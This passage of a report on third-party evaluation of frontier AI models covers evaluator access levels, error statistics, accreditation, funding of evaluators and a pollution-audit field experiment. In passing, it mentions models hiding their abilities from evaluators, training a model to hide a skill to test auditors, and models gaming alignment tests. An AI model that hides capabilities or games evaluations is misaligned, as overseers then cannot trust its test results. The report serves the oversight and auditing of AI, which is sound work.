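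| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internal values | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine all internal values and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues believe their levels correspond to three descriptions of appropriate access in the EU Code of Practice: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative processes". The AI Office could interpret the Code differently and decide that best practice requires more than AL1.

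They argue that more access reduces both false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where it overstates one. With a version of the model that never refuses, an evaluator can tell whether the model is unable to complete a task or is refusing to. An evaluator with access to the model's internal values can find weaknesses that ordinary requests do not expose. More time lets the evaluator repair broken tasks, repeat surprising results and run more tests.

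The effect of running more tests is easy to calculate. Suppose the threshold is a 40% success rate, and the evaluator can run either 40 or 200 comparable, independent tasks. A model with a true success rate of *p* passes undetected if it solves fewer than 40% of *n* tasks, which has probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* below 0.4*n*. For one model just above the threshold and another just below it, the chances of error are:

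| True success rate | Kind of error | With 40 tasks | With 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | False negative: the score falls below 40% | 21% | 7% |
| 35% | False positive: the score is 40% or more | 31% | 8% |

Evaluators often don't have time for this. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluations have lasted more than 20 business days.

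Grey-box access can save time on some tests. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, usually reported as a logarithm, or log-probability. If the correct answer to a multiple-choice question has a log-probability of −1.2, the model will choose it about 30% of the time, because e⁻¹·² is about 0.3. An evaluator who can see the log-probability does not have to estimate that rate by asking the question dozens of times. This shortcut is much less useful for a hacking task, where success depends on hundreds of actions.

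Deeper access can also create false positives if the evaluator does not say which threat the test represents. Retraining a model to be a better hacker shows what a thief with the model's weights could do, but it may greatly overstate the danger from a customer who can only type requests into the public product. Evaluators should report results for these two threats separately.

Labs have some good reasons to limit access. Someone who can see a model's log-probabilities can work out details of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry one lab's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest controls used in other industries, such as temporary accounts that show evaluators only what they need. These controls take staff time, but they are a better way to manage the risk than limiting access so much that the test is weaker.

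### What existing accreditation covers

Accreditation for AI audits already exists, but it mostly covers auditing how organisations manage AI rather than testing models. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An auditor who met the standard could check whether the lab in the invented example had a procedure for approving its tests, but might not be able to design a hacking test or recognise when a model is hiding its abilities.

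The general standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, sounds closer to what evaluators do. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that a laboratory can show it applies a method properly without showing that the method supports the conclusion. It could run the same 40 tasks flawlessly and still learn little about whether the model would help a real attacker. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the criteria and institutions needed to accredit or certify AI evaluators do not exist yet.

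Newer schemes are moving towards technical testing. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has joined with the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) to combine SOC 2 with AIUC-1. SOC 2 is an established examination of a company's controls, and AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. The combined assessment should suit a business that wants to buy an AI agent, but it does not obviously test whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

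The Linux Foundation also created the Appia Foundation to write public specifications that companies can use to show their AI systems meet defined criteria. Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Creates the Appia Foundation to Establish Standardized Specifications* lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first members. Their engineers know what is practical, but a standard for judging frontier labs would need to be written by people who don't work for those labs.

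Evaluators can already agree on what to write down, even where they disagree about what a result means. The proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests includes a template for evaluators and a summary of its criteria that outsiders can use to grade a finished report. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives wider guidance to outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. But in its account of the network's discussions, UK AISI still considered it an open question what evaluators should disclose and how flexible their report templates should be.

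Both papers also call for someone to inspect the reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron accounting scandal. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body might work. It would examine a random sample of assessments, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. If a verification organisation could not support its conclusions, it would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

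Kalkar and colleagues also propose testing individual evaluators on cases with known answers, as forensic laboratories do, sometimes without telling them which cases are tests. The oversight body could train a model to hide a skill and see which evaluators found it. Repeated failure would be a good reason to withhold accreditation, though success would not prove that an evaluator could find a hidden skill that had emerged naturally.

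### Who pays the evaluator

METR takes no fees from labs, whereas Accenture charges Anthropic, as a commercial auditor normally would. A nonprofit funded by donors does not need a lab's fees, but it still needs the lab to give it access again. It also depends on its donors, who may have financial interests or strong views about AI.

Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. They want frontier companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money. This could start quickly, since the labs already belong to the forum. But because the forum is the labs' own industry body, it should not go on to decide which evaluators get paid.

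Kalkar and colleagues propose making contributions to the fund compulsory and keeping both companies and evaluators out of its management. An independent administrator would choose an evaluator for each job. A company could object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick the replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block a repeat.

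They compare this with several existing arrangements. American drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their medicines, and public companies must help fund the board that oversees their auditors. Meta created a trust, initially with $130 million over six years, to fund the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Meta's content decisions. The trust separates the board's contracts from Meta, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta to add money. A voluntary fund for AI evaluators would have the same weakness.

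Labs can afford the fees. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which the main duties in California and Illinois begin, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Who controls the choice of evaluator matters much more than the fees. Even a compulsory fund would achieve little if the company could refuse access to the chosen evaluator, so the law would need to guarantee access as well as funding.

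### Lessons from pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The state required many industrial plants to have annual pollution audits, and each plant normally hired its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. About half were randomly assigned to new rules, and the rest stayed under the old ones.

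The researchers assigned auditors to the first group at random. A central pool paid those auditors a fixed fee, and independent technical staff repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

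The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment is the easiest of these changes to copy in AI. Random assignment is harder because it relies on having many auditors who can do much the same work, as Gujarat did. If only four groups can test a model's hacking skill, and one has a conflict of interest and another has no free staff, the administrator can only draw between two groups that the lab already knows well. Random assignment would still stop the lab from dismissing a critic, although an administrator might sensibly choose by expertise instead.

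Re-checks are the hardest part to copy. An inspector in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant against a legal limit. Suppose one AI evaluator reports that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and a second team gets 18 of 40 on a fresh set. The 95% interval for the difference between the true success rates is roughly

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40)

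or from −6 to 36 percentage points. The evaluators may both be honest and careful, and a bonus for matching the second result would partly reward luck. Nor would a perfect match show that either set of tasks measured the danger.

Inspectors can still re-check many of the facts behind the score by confirming the model version, rerunning the same tasks with the same settings, regrading a sample of transcripts and looking for missing runs. A central fund could start with these checks. They would expose an evaluator who had ignored the ten dropped tasks, even if experts never agreed on the right threshold for hacking.

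### Accreditation now or evidence first

Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that qualifications for assessors should be set soon. She warns that two labs could keep the promise they made in the White House Accord with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and outside checks on the assessors' work. She adds that accreditation, "where appropriate", would help verify that an assessor is competent and impartial.

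Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain customers if companies had to use accredited firms. Her main examples are still sound. A firm should not assess controls that it helped to design, and readers need to know which risks an assessment left out. Evaluators made a related demand about commercial ties in their open letter.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the discussion of auditing has moved faster than the science. She was writing for herself rather than for METR, and her concern is loss of control. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk and that companies' claims about it are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them.

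She would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for evidence in many ways, and publishing as much of it as possible. Other labs could then copy useful safeguards, and scientists outside the industry could help decide what counts as safe enough. Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a lenient one.

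Accreditation requires someone to decide in advance what counts as good work. If the people setting the standard don't know how to detect a deceptive model, accreditation could give a weak method undeserved authority and keep out a newcomer with a better one. Cotra has the stronger argument on tests for loss of control.

But her objection does not apply to every requirement. An accrediting body can already check, without knowing how to measure loss of control, whether an evaluator owns shares in the lab, protects secret data, keeps complete records and reports the limits on its access. Kalkar and colleagues propose a gradual approach. Organisations would first qualify for specific categories of work, based on their expertise and quality management, and would have to say when no reliable method existed for a question. Requirements to use particular methods would come later, as researchers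 validated those methods.

Publishing evidence also has limits as a check on evaluators. Few outsiders have time to study a long technical report, and some evidence would help attackers. Cotra accepts that complete transparency is impossible and says that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which she co-wrote, described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Six weeks after her article, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment. An evaluator can commit to publishing everything it can, but it needs a contract or law to limit what the lab can remove.
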